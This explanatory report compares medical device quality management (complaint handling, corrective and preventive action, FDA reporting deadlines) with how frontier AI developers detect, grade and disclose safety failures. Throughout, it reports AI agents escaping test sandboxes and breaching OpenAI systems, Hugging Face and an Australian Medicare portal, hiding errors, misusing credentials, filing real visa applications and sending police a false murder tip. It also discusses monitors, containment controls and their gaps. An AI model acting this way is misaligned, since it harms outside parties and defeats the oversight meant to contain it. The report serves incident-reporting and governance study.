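# Medical device quality management as a model for handling safety failures at AI developers

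## What the device rules require and what counts as a safety failure in AI development

A quality management system (QMS) is the set of documented procedures, responsibilities and records an organisation uses to control how it designs, makes, monitors and corrects its product. The law requires most medical device makers to run one. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes the rule and inspects manufacturers for compliance. No comparable US rule covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

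In 2026, AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools, broke out of test environments and into the systems of outside companies. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists several such events and argues that current reporting regimes do not reliably lead to independent investigations or to safety improvements across the industry. Medical device makers routinely investigate failures and act on the findings, and the law has long required them to do so. Their system is therefore an obvious place to look for methods, although they build a very different kind of product and still have to recall some of what they sell.

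### The parts of a quality management system

eCFR's *Quality System Regulation* (2024), the US rule in force until 2026, defined a complaint as any written, electronic or oral communication that alleges a deficiency in a device after its release. For example, a hospital would be making a complaint if it wrote to a manufacturer that an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, had stopped without sounding its alarm.

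The manufacturer checks the pump against its specifications. If they require an alarm within five seconds of a stoppage and this pump gave none, that is a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a stated requirement. Processes can also fail to meet requirements. If a technician skips a scheduled alarm test, that is a nonconformity even if every pump works.

A problem this serious goes into corrective and preventive action (CAPA), the process that takes a recorded problem through investigation and a fix to a check that the fix worked. Repairing the hospital's pump is a correction, because it fixes the immediate problem but not its cause. If engineers trace the silence to a timing fault in the alarm software, rewriting that software is a corrective action, because it removes the cause so that the problem does not recur. Making the same change in another pump model that shares the code but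 has never failed is a preventive action. FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), the notice that set out the current rule, adds that manufacturers must verify or validate corrective and preventive actions to make sure that they work and do not damage the finished device in some other way.

New alarm software changes the design, so it has to go through design controls, the required sequence of design inputs, outputs, reviews, verification, validation, transfer to production and controlled changes. Verification checks whether the design meets its specification, and validation checks whether the product meets users' needs in its intended use. In *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a set of FDA training slides, Tartal describes verification as "I made the device correctly" and validation as "I made the correct device". Engineers keep the evidence in the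 design history file, which shows how the manufacturer developed and approved the design. Other records contain the instructions for building the device and the history of what the factory built. Under change control, the manufacturer cannot release the new software until someone has assessed, tested, approved and recorded it.

Management review and audits cover the whole QMS. In management review, senior managers assess at set intervals whether the QMS is suitable and effective. They must consider CAPA results, among other information. Auditors, who have no direct responsibility for the work they examine, check whether staff follow the procedures and whether the procedures are effective. An audit finding can lead to a corrective action. The older rule required manufacturers to investigate nonconformities in their products, processes and quality system.

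### The rule change of 2 February 2026

FDA first prescribed manufacturing practices for devices in 1978. In 1990 Congress allowed the agency to add design controls, after findings that faulty design caused a significant share of recalls. Tartal cites a study which concluded that adequate design controls might have prevented 44% of the voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. FDA issued the Quality System Regulation in 1996, and it took effect in June 1997. Also in 1996, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued its own standard for device makers, ISO 13485, and each revision brought it closer to the American rule. By the 2016 edition, the two overlapped so much that firms selling both in the United States and abroad were doing much of the same work twice.

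On 2 February 2026 the Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR) replaced the older regulation. It incorporates ISO 13485:2016 by reference, which gives a privately written standard the force of federal law, and keeps a few additional American provisions. The text in eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024) has two subparts, down from fifteen in the old regulation. If a manufacturer fails to comply, its device is legally adulterated, whether or not it has hurt anyone.

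The rule changed more in form than in substance, and FDA considers the old and new requirements "substantially similar" when taken as a whole. One exception is that the rule now specifically requires risk management, according to the agency's overview page, FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). Another is that investigators may now read the internal audits and management reviews that the old rule kept from them, according to the agency's answers to common questions in FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026).

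Several familiar names also disappeared from the legal text, though the older ones, CAPA above all, remain in common use.

| Older term | Section in the 1996 rule | Current term | Where it now stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint files | §820.198 | Complaint handling | ISO 13485 clause 8.2.2, with §820.35(a) |
| Nonconforming product | §820.90 | Control of nonconforming product | ISO 13485 clause 8.3 |
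| CAPA | §820.100 | Corrective action and preventive action, as separate headings | ISO 13485 clause 8.5 (corrective action at 8.5.2) |
| Design controls | §820.30 | Design and development | ISO 13485 clause 7.3, through §820.10(c) |
| Design changes | §820.30(i) | Design and development changes | ISO 13485 clause 7.3.9 |
| Design history file | §820.30(j) | Design and development file | ISO 13485 clause 7.3.10 |

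Manufacturers often break the clauses that deal most directly with failures. Medmarc's *FDA QSR to QMSR* (2026), a July presentation for the device industry, lists 45 citations for corrective action and 43 for complaint handling. Only the planning of product realization was cited more often, with 71 citations.

### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network predicts what comes next more accurately. Nobody writes rules of conduct into the network at this stage. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

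Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, a grader (often another piece of software) scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. A flaw in the grader therefore reinforces the wrong behaviour. During and after training, testers evaluate what the model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer networks, and how it behaves when it has the chance to cheat or exceed its instructions. They usually run risky tests in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems.

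Staff commonly use a new model inside the company before its public release. On release, customers reach it through an app or a programming interface, and the developer adds standing instructions, filters that block certain requests, and monitoring for misuse or odd behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale once outsiders have access. Alignment tests check whether the model pursues what its developer and users intend.

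Much can go wrong before a model is released. OpenAI accepts this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The device rules define complaints as concerning only released products, so a developer that copied only the complaint file would miss failures in its own laboratory. It would need the broader category of nonconformity, which it can apply only if it has written down what its models, tests and safeguards must do.

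### Three kinds of safety failure

AI safety failures fall into three kinds, each with a recent example at OpenAI:

- Harmful behaviour by the model: unreleased models hid errors and misused credentials, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*.
- An error in the developer's own process: researchers ran a security evaluation in the summer of 2026 with insufficient safeguards around the models, in the judgement of Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*.
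- A failed safeguard: models got past the controls that OpenAI had built to isolate them during cybersecurity evaluations, as the company recounts in OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

The process error and the failed safeguard were part of the same event, as was a further case of harmful behaviour. After getting past the isolation controls, the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. An investigator who classified the whole event as model misbehaviour would examine the training but might never ask who approved the test or why the isolation failed, and each of those questions involves different people and a different fix.

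Accounts of the event differ on whether the process was in error. Matias and Zhang call the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI says they were reduced to allow full testing of cyber risks, which makes the reduction deliberate. In a working QMS, the answer would depend on whether OpenAI had set a written minimum for containment in such tests. If it had, and this test fell below that minimum, the company had a process nonconformity. If it had not, the missing requirement is itself the finding, and the corrective action is to write one.

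The three kinds fit the device vocabulary fairly well. A model's behaviour corresponds to the product, and a badly planned evaluation to a process. Safeguards are harder to classify, because a filter on a released model is part of what the customer gets, while a sandbox is closer to test equipment. Device makers have duties for test equipment too. The 1996 rule required them to ensure that it was suitable for its purpose and could produce valid results, and to check and maintain it routinely. A developer could apply the same duty to a sandbox with little adaptation.

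By the autumn OpenAI had begun to build something like the first stage of such a system. It disclosed the six further incidents on 16 September 2026, and *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was rolling out a new process for staff to raise safety issues internally.

### Where a model differs from a device

Device rules start from intended use. The manufacturer states what the device is for and who will use it, derives requirements from that statement, and tests against them. In a worked example from Tartal, a firm turns the word "portable" into a weight requirement of 3 lb, give or take 1 lb, and later has Coast Guard personnel carry production units in their emergency bags and report back. A frontier AI developer has no comparable statement to derive requirements from or validate against, because the same model drafts letters, writes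 software and works for hours on a company's network, and customers find uses that the developer never listed. The developer can still specify what a model must never do and test for that, but this is narrower than validating a device for its intended use.

*Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* (2025) explains that US and European device law does not automatically class a general-purpose language model as a device. A model adapted for a specific medical purpose may count as one, and the requirements then apply to its entire development lifecycle, including general-purpose training that most likely never followed them. The eCFR text of the QMSR excludes component makers, though it encourages them to consider its provisions. A developer that sells access to its model for others to build on closely resembles a component maker, so copying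 the device rule literally could exclude frontier developers altogether.

Devices also come in fixed units. The QMSR defines a batch or lot as components or finished devices of a single type, model or software version (among other attributes), made under essentially the same conditions and intended to have uniform characteristics within specified limits. Model weights meet part of this definition more fully than physical devices can, because every copy of the file is identical. But the model's behaviour still varies with the prompt, the tools and documents it can reach, and usually an element of chance in the choice of each word. Developers also often revise the weights, the standing instructions and the filters, sometimes without changing the product name. An incident record that gives only the model's name may therefore not identify what the user was dealing with.

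Learned behaviour is the hardest difference to work around. An engineer can open the pump's alarm software and find the faulty line, but a trained model has no such line, and a developer may know that a model misused a credential without knowing why. OpenAI says that "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability makes it hard for safety cases, which are structured and evidence-based arguments about risk, to be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Corrective action is affected most because, by definition, it removes the cause of a failure. A developer that cannot find the cause may be able to make only corrections, which fix the failure without removing its cause.

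Where inspection and testing could not fully verify the results of a process, the 1996 device rule required the manufacturer to validate the process itself to a high degree of assurance. Sterilisation is the standard example, since testing an item for sterility generally spoils it. By the same logic, an AI developer would have to show that its training process consistently produces acceptable models. That standard would be demanding because training runs are very expensive and seldom repeat the previous one exactly.

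### What others have proposed

No one appears to have published a proposal to apply device CAPA to frontier developers, though some proposals cover single parts of it. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues would extend adverse event reporting, long established in healthcare and transport, to frontier AI because many risks appear only after deployment. *Deployment corrections* (2023) recommends that developers prepare to restrict a deployed model if it proves dangerous, for instance by blocking particular users. In device terms, such restrictions are mostly corrections, because they contain the problem but leave its cause in the model. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) sets out a framework for internal audits of algorithms and draws on literature about device design controls. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) addresses outside scrutiny and draws on safety-critical engineering, including the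 lesson that organisations can often avert catastrophic accidents by learning from near misses.

Other work draws on general quality management or failure analysis. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) compares a frontier developer's safety policy to a QMS under ISO 9001, the general standard from which the device standard developed, but it is about how developers describe potential attackers. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, recommends mature failure analysis for AI systems, including long-term monitoring for recurrence, but does not specifically address frontier developers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that the use of established risk management in frontier AI is still comparatively limited.

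European law comes closest to a complete system. In July 2026 standards bodies published EN 18286, a quality management standard written to support Article 17 of the EU AI Act. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) describes it as particularly relevant to providers of high-risk AI systems. The standard covers changes, monitoring after release, serious incidents and nonconformities, according to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026). Under the draft in ELOT's *prEN 18286*, device makers would incorporate it into their existing ISO 13485 systems. However, high-risk systems are products for particular sensitive purposes, so the standard relies on a stated intended use, which a frontier model lacks. The Act sets fewer duties for providers of general-purpose models. According to *Design of a Quality Management System* (2024), these include tracking, documenting and promptly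 reporting serious incidents and corrective actions to the EU's AI Office.

Anyone who wants to judge device CAPA as a model for frontier developers therefore has to piece together the comparison from the device rules, the record of device makers that followed them well or badly, and what AI developers have disclosed about their own failures.

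## How a failure is noticed, graded and reported

A quality system can act only on recorded failures. For medical devices, the law specifies what staff must record, which failures they must report to the regulator and how many days they have to do so. Unlike most device makers, AI developers can search complete logs of what their products did, but far fewer rules govern how they handle the failures they find.

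### Device complaints and adverse event reports

Even a passing remark can be a complaint. If a nurse mentions to a sales representative that a pump's alarm seems quiet, the manufacturer needs a procedure that gets her comment into its complaint files. ISO 13485 requires staff to evaluate the complaint and decide whether to investigate it and whether to report it to the authorities. They may decline to investigate, but they must document why. When they investigate, the QMSR requires a record that includes the device's identifier, the date, the details of the complaint and any corrective action or reply.

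The duty to tell FDA comes from a separate regulation, 21 CFR Part 803. A manufacturer must report when information from any source reasonably suggests that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. A pump that stops silently would normally meet this test even if a nurse noticed in time to prevent harm.

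The manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report an event to FDA, counted from the day any of its employees becomes aware of it. The limit falls to five working days if action is needed to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if FDA has asked in writing for faster reports. Hospitals have ten working days. A manufacturer that lacks some of the facts must still report on time and send a supplement within 30 days of learning more.

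Under another regulation, 21 CFR Part 806, a manufacturer that repairs, relabels or withdraws devices already in use to reduce a risk to health must tell FDA within ten working days of starting. If it decides that such an action is not reportable, it must record the action and its reasons for not reporting it. FDA can therefore learn of a problem from the fix even if no one reported an injury.

### Trend analysis

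Most complaints never reach FDA, and a single one rarely justifies a full CAPA, so manufacturers count them. Suppose a firm normally receives four complaints a month about quiet pump alarms. If complaints arrive independently, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, here two. A common rule sets the alert level three standard deviations above the mean, at ten. The count would exceed ten by chance in only about three months out of a thousand. If eleven complaints arrive in one month, the firm opens a CAPA, even if nobody was hurt and no single complaint looked serious.

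The number of complaints should be divided by the number of devices in use, because twice as many pumps will produce about twice as many complaints even if quality has not changed. The FDA's 1996 quality system rule required manufacturers to analyse complaints, returned products, service records and other sources for recurring problems, using statistics where necessary, and ISO 13485 has a similar clause. Under Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must also report certain statistically significant increases in incidents that are not individually serious.

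An incident at Anthropic shows how the same reasoning would apply to a model. In a company test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, and the department processed none of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one to May and nineteen to August.

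The rise from one to nineteen may not be a trend, because Anthropic may have run the task more often in August. Only a count of runs could settle that. Under device-style intake, the May application alone would have justified an investigation if anyone had noticed it, because it was a false submission to a live government site.

### How AI developers notice failures

AI developers can look for failures themselves, while device makers depend heavily on users to report them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, which Anthropic built to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over the transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found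 several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though no model had compromised an outside system as a result. A device maker would record each of these misconfigurations as a nonconformity in its test equipment.

The largest known search of this kind covered 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, which had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access when they were online. Trend analysis is meant to find patterns like this, where every case involves the same supplier.

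OpenAI uses models to search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that something ChatGPT did worsened a user's mood. OpenAI then clusters the findings into themes. This resembles trend analysis, but a device maker would also decide in advance how large a cluster must grow before someone has to open an investigation.

Staff can also report failures. Under the framework OpenAI published in September 2026, any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment for review by the safety and alignment teams, and an employee who wants a case disclosed but is overruled can take it to senior leadership, as Fried and Sabin report. A separate OpenAI policy asks staff to escalate safety concerns that discussion has not resolved. Part 803 gives the individual employee more weight, because the company is legally considered to know whatever any one employee knows, and the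 deadline runs whether or not a manager agrees that the event matters.

OpenAI disclosed six incidents with the framework, and Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour observed in the six months before September 2026. If both are right, several months passed before anyone at the company noticed the earliest incident.

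Outsiders found some of the most serious failures. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A month later, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history of a dormant German wiki for software developers and described roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left there. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

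OpenAI treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and the wiki posts as something closer to a research finding, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Medical device complaint handling is meant to prevent this kind of early sorting by having staff record an event before they decide which team should deal with it.

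An outsider who wants to report a failure also has to find the right channel. OpenAI has a formal process for reports of security vulnerabilities, with a public identifier for each one, but directs reports about model behaviour to other channels. A device manufacturer may divide the work internally in the same way, but a report of a failure counts as a complaint whichever employee receives it.

### Control incidents and near misses

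In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. This voluntary guidance is the closest thing so far to a common vocabulary for these events. It uses "super intelligence", the government's term for highly capable AI.

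It defines a control incident as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent obeys a malicious command that someone hid in a web page, the event is not a control incident, at least as regards its primary cause. An event can be a control incident even if it harms no outsiders. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

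The ten practices fall into five stages. To prepare, a developer builds technical controls and gets its staff ready to respond. To detect failures, it monitors for unexpected activity and validates and secures the monitors themselves. To respond, it collects and analyses evidence and shuts down the unwanted activity. To recover, it verifies and strengthens containment before agents resume work. Finally, it reports to affected parties, the government and the public. Most of this has a counterpart in medical device quality management. For example, the requirement to strengthen containment before restarting resembles the rule that a manufacturer must deal with nonconforming product before releasing more of it.

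A control incident is defined more broadly than a nonconformity, in that it also includes breaches of implicit limits, so an agent can cause an incident by doing something that nobody thought to forbid. For devices, complaint handling covers many similar cases, because a user can allege a deficiency that no specification mentions.

The guidance largely leaves grading to developers, who are expected to set severity scores for incidents and near misses, and it lists severity scoring among the areas for future work. Anthropic's disclosures indicate what a scale might measure. Anthropic noted that in its four cybersecurity incidents the models stayed within the exercise they had been set, each incident involved a single copy of the model, and no model tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates a later group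 of cases, including the visa applications, as significantly less severe, with minimal real-world impact. These criteria are sensible, but they would be more credible if the developer had set them beforehand, since a company that grades its own failures could otherwise pick whichever criteria favour it.

### Reporting duties compared

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agents have broken out of a test. Hoefer reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and has put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process. The actual deadlines come from state law, European law and company policy.

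| Regime | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device events, 21 CFR Part 803 | A possible link to death or serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | 30 calendar days from awareness; 5 working days in urgent cases | In force |
| US device corrections and removals, 21 CFR Part 806 | Action on devices in use to reduce a risk to health | 10 working days from starting the action | In force |
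| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially the same definition as California's | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A "serious incident" | From awareness: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Applied by signatories since August 2025 |
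| OpenAI's targets for public disclosure | A case of misalignment that OpenAI decides to disclose | 6 business days if ready for disclosure; 12 after a minor investigation; no fixed number after a larger one | Voluntary, announced September 2026 |

Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, with the same 72-hour limit and starting date as New York's. When OpenAI announced that it was working on its own framework, it said neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had already signed the EU code.

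Part 803 sets the shortest deadline for the most dangerous events, whereas OpenAI's framework sets the shortest disclosure target for cases that need no further investigation and generally puts complex cases involving third parties on the slowest track. That order is understandable for a public report, which has to be accurate and must not expose another organisation's weaknesses, but it would be a poor one for warning the people affected or the government. OpenAI says that it may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating. A fixed deadline for that notice would bring the framework much closer to Part 803.

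Candid reports also create legal risk. Hoefer observes that an account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. Part 803 partly addresses this by stating that a report is not necessarily an admission that the device or the company caused the event. The AI regimes could easily adopt the same provision, though it would not keep the underlying facts out of court.

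### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

California said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That is unsurprising given the law's wording. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois also use.

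Three of the four categories require actual harm: death or injury resulting from theft of model weights or tampering with them, death or injury resulting from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

The fourth category requires no injury, but three conditions must all hold. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the first condition clearly holds, because the public accounts did not cover whether the agents tried to hide their actions. They think the second is arguably met,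 because OpenAI was testing hacking skill inside a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. The third is the hardest to satisfy because the damage was limited.

Part 803 sets a much lower standard of proof than California does for frontier developers. A device maker must report when information "reasonably suggests" that its product may have been involved, and it fills in the details later. A frontier developer must first establish that an incident involved deception and demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot know this without investigating, and that reporting is supposed to produce such information.

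The device test, copied word for word, would not have covered the breach either, because a second break-in by agents at a company like Hugging Face would still be unlikely to kill or seriously injure anyone. The useful part of the test is that it considers recurrence. An AI law could base reporting on what would probably happen if the same failure recurred in a more capable model or on a more sensitive network. Almost any containment failure might then qualify, which would be a serious objection if each report took a lot of work. The state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, so a broad trigger seems manageable.

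In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that expanding current laws would be a longer-lasting solution. The state's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). As California implements SB 53, it can still choose how officials should sort the reports they receive (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026).

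OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the breach, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta note that it is still unclear whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the breach at all, because the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes a hack that causes no injury or serious damage.

### The false police tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic was having the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. These details, and the dates that follow, come from ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved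 Philly murder* (2026).

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The published dates do not show when Anthropic finished assessing the incident, so those nine days cannot be divided between assessment and notification. Detection took almost nine-tenths of the 81 days. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable.

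A device-style deadline starts when the company becomes aware of a failure, so it would have covered only the last nine days, not the 72 days before anyone at Anthropic knew. Anthropic would easily have met the ordinary 30-day limit. It would have missed the urgent limit of five working days, since seven passed, and New York's 72-hour limit. However, a tip that reached no investigator would probably not have triggered either of these shorter limits.

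Complaints would not have shortened those 72 days either, because the police did not know that a model had written to them. A developer would instead need a deadline for its monitors to review the transcripts after a test. If Anthropic had required this within a week for any test on live websites, a late review would have been a process nonconformity from the day the deadline passed.

Even a timely check might have missed the tip. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but did not forbid submitting forms. A monitor that compared the transcript only with those instructions could have failed to flag the tip. The wider definition of a control incident helps here, because the operator of a web-browsing test would surely object to false evidence in a murder case, whether or not the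 instructions mentioned it.

OpenAI's handling of a breach in Australia better illustrates the need for a reporting deadline. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal, waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Device makers avoid this delay by filing what they know on time and adding to it later.

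### Whether agents produce too many anomalies

The main practical objection to complaint-style handling is volume. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 harmless transcripts would raise about 48,000 false alarms across the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched. No company could open a file on each one, assign an investigator and document the outcome. Agents also constantly do odd things, most of them trivial, and staff who must write up each one may stop reading carefully.

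The usual reply is that developers can grade anomalies by severity, investigate the serious ones individually and sample the rest. Device regulation already works partly this way. FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, and since 2018 it has let manufacturers of many device types summarise routine malfunctions every quarter, while deaths and serious injuries still need individual reports. But summary reporting can keep incidents out of public view. Kaiser Health News reported in 2019 that under an older programme manufacturers had filed at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016 in a database the public could not see. FDA closed the programme that year.

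Developers can answer much of the objection by grading failures by the harm they could have caused. The police tip caused little harm because it ended up in spam, which had nothing to do with Anthropic's safeguards. A scale based on actual harm would put it near the bottom. The device test would grade it higher because that test is based on what could happen if the failure recurred, and the next false tip might reach a detective.

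Sampling is a weaker answer because the worst failures are also very rare. If reviewers read a random 1% of transcripts, they have a 99% chance of missing an incident that appears in only one transcript. If they find no failures in a random sample of n transcripts, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. For a sample of 3,000, that limit is one in 1,000, which still allows for up to 481,000 failures among 481 million transcripts. To be equally confident that the whole collection held no more than four failures, they would have to read about 217 million transcripts, or 45% of the collection, and find no failures.

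Sampling transcripts suits common, minor anomalies, where a developer mainly wants to know whether the rate is rising. To find rare, serious ones, the developer has to screen every transcript with an automated monitor, and the results depend on how accurate the monitor is. The developer can test the monitor by planting known failures among the transcripts and counting how many it catches.

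## The corrective action process, step by step

Once a device maker has recorded a failure, clause 8.5.2 of ISO 13485, reproduced in *ISO 13485:2016 REFERENCE*, requires it to review the nonconformity, determine the causes, and decide whether it must act to prevent a recurrence. The manufacturer must then plan and carry out any action, verify that the action does not make the device less safe, and review whether it worked. Clause 8.5.3 sets almost the same requirements for preventive action. The former US rule, 21 CFR 820.100, also required the manufacturer to tell the people directly responsible for quality about the problem and to present both the problem and the action to management.

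### The nine steps

In the FDA training talk *Corrective and Preventive Actions*, Tartal refers manufacturers who want practical detail to the Global Harmonization Task Force's *Guidance on corrective action and preventive action and related QMS processes* (2010), which regulators and industry wrote together. The task force avoids the acronym CAPA because people had wrongly taken it to mean that every corrective action needs an accompanying preventive action. The table below combines the guidance with the two sets of rules.

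| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | A complaint, alarm, audit finding or trend | A written statement of which requirement the product or process missed | The statement describes a symptom or assumes a cause |
| Contain it | The statement and a first estimate of risk | Stopped shipments, quarantined stock or a warning to users | Staff treat containment as the solution and close the file |
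| Find how far it extends | Records from other products, sites and teams | A list of everything affected | The search covers only the unit that someone complained about |
| Investigate the cause | A plan, evidence and earlier investigations | Causes and contributing factors, each linked to evidence | Investigators stop at the first plausible cause |
| Choose an action in proportion to risk | The causes and the risk | Actions with owners, dates and acceptance criteria | The firm retrains its staff, again |
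| Verify it | The proposed action | Evidence that it removes the cause and creates no new risk | Tests repeat only the original failure |
| Implement it | The approved action | A changed design, procedure or process, with a record | The action stays on paper |
| Tell those responsible | The problem and the action | Staff who know what changed and why | News stays within the team that found the problem |
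| Put it before management | A summary of problems and actions | Decisions on priorities, money and people | Managers get a summary that omits what matters |

The order is not strict. If a pump might stop silently, the manufacturer should stop shipping it before anyone knows why, and change the containment later if the investigation shows that the problem is elsewhere.

Most nonconformities do not go through all nine steps. The task force gives the example of a research report that should have recorded the supplier of an electronic board. If the report names the supplier but omits the reference number, and this happened only once, the firm can leave it alone. If the name is missing too, someone fills it in, which is a correction. If several reports have the same gap and staff do not know the procedure well, the firm fills in what it can and also opens an investigation, because the fault probably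 lies in the procedure.

The firm has to set the thresholds for these choices beforehand and send some events, such as an alleged death, straight to investigation. The task force concedes that thresholds are hard to set for new technology, and advises firms to plan to have people who can revise them as evidence comes in. AI developers face this difficulty with almost every new model.

Investigators should expect several causes and should not stop early, but they need a defined end point because an exhaustive inquiry delays the fix. The task force suggests that investigators have probably found the significant causes if removing those found so far would correct 80% of the effects. It also counts a failure to act as a cause only if a procedure, a standard or reasonable expectation already required somebody to act.

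When Tartal worked as an auditor and saw a firm repeatedly use training as the corrective action, he questioned how much anyone had investigated. He has also seen companies identify the right action and then never carry it out. ISO 13485 now requires firms to implement corrective action "without undue delay", a duty that BSI's *ISO 13485 Expert Commentary* lists among the 2016 changes.

In *Analysis of FDA warning letters issued to US medical device companies*, Anderson and Tan (2023) counted 407 CAPA violations in 355 letters sent between 2013 and 2019. FDA cited the general duty to establish and maintain procedures in 72% of cases and the duty to investigate causes in only 2%. The low figure for investigation does not necessarily mean that device makers investigate well, because an inspector who finds no working procedure can cite that alone. Anderson and Tan also note that in letters from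 2002 to 2007, the agency most often cited analysis, investigation, choice of action and verification.

### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face breach

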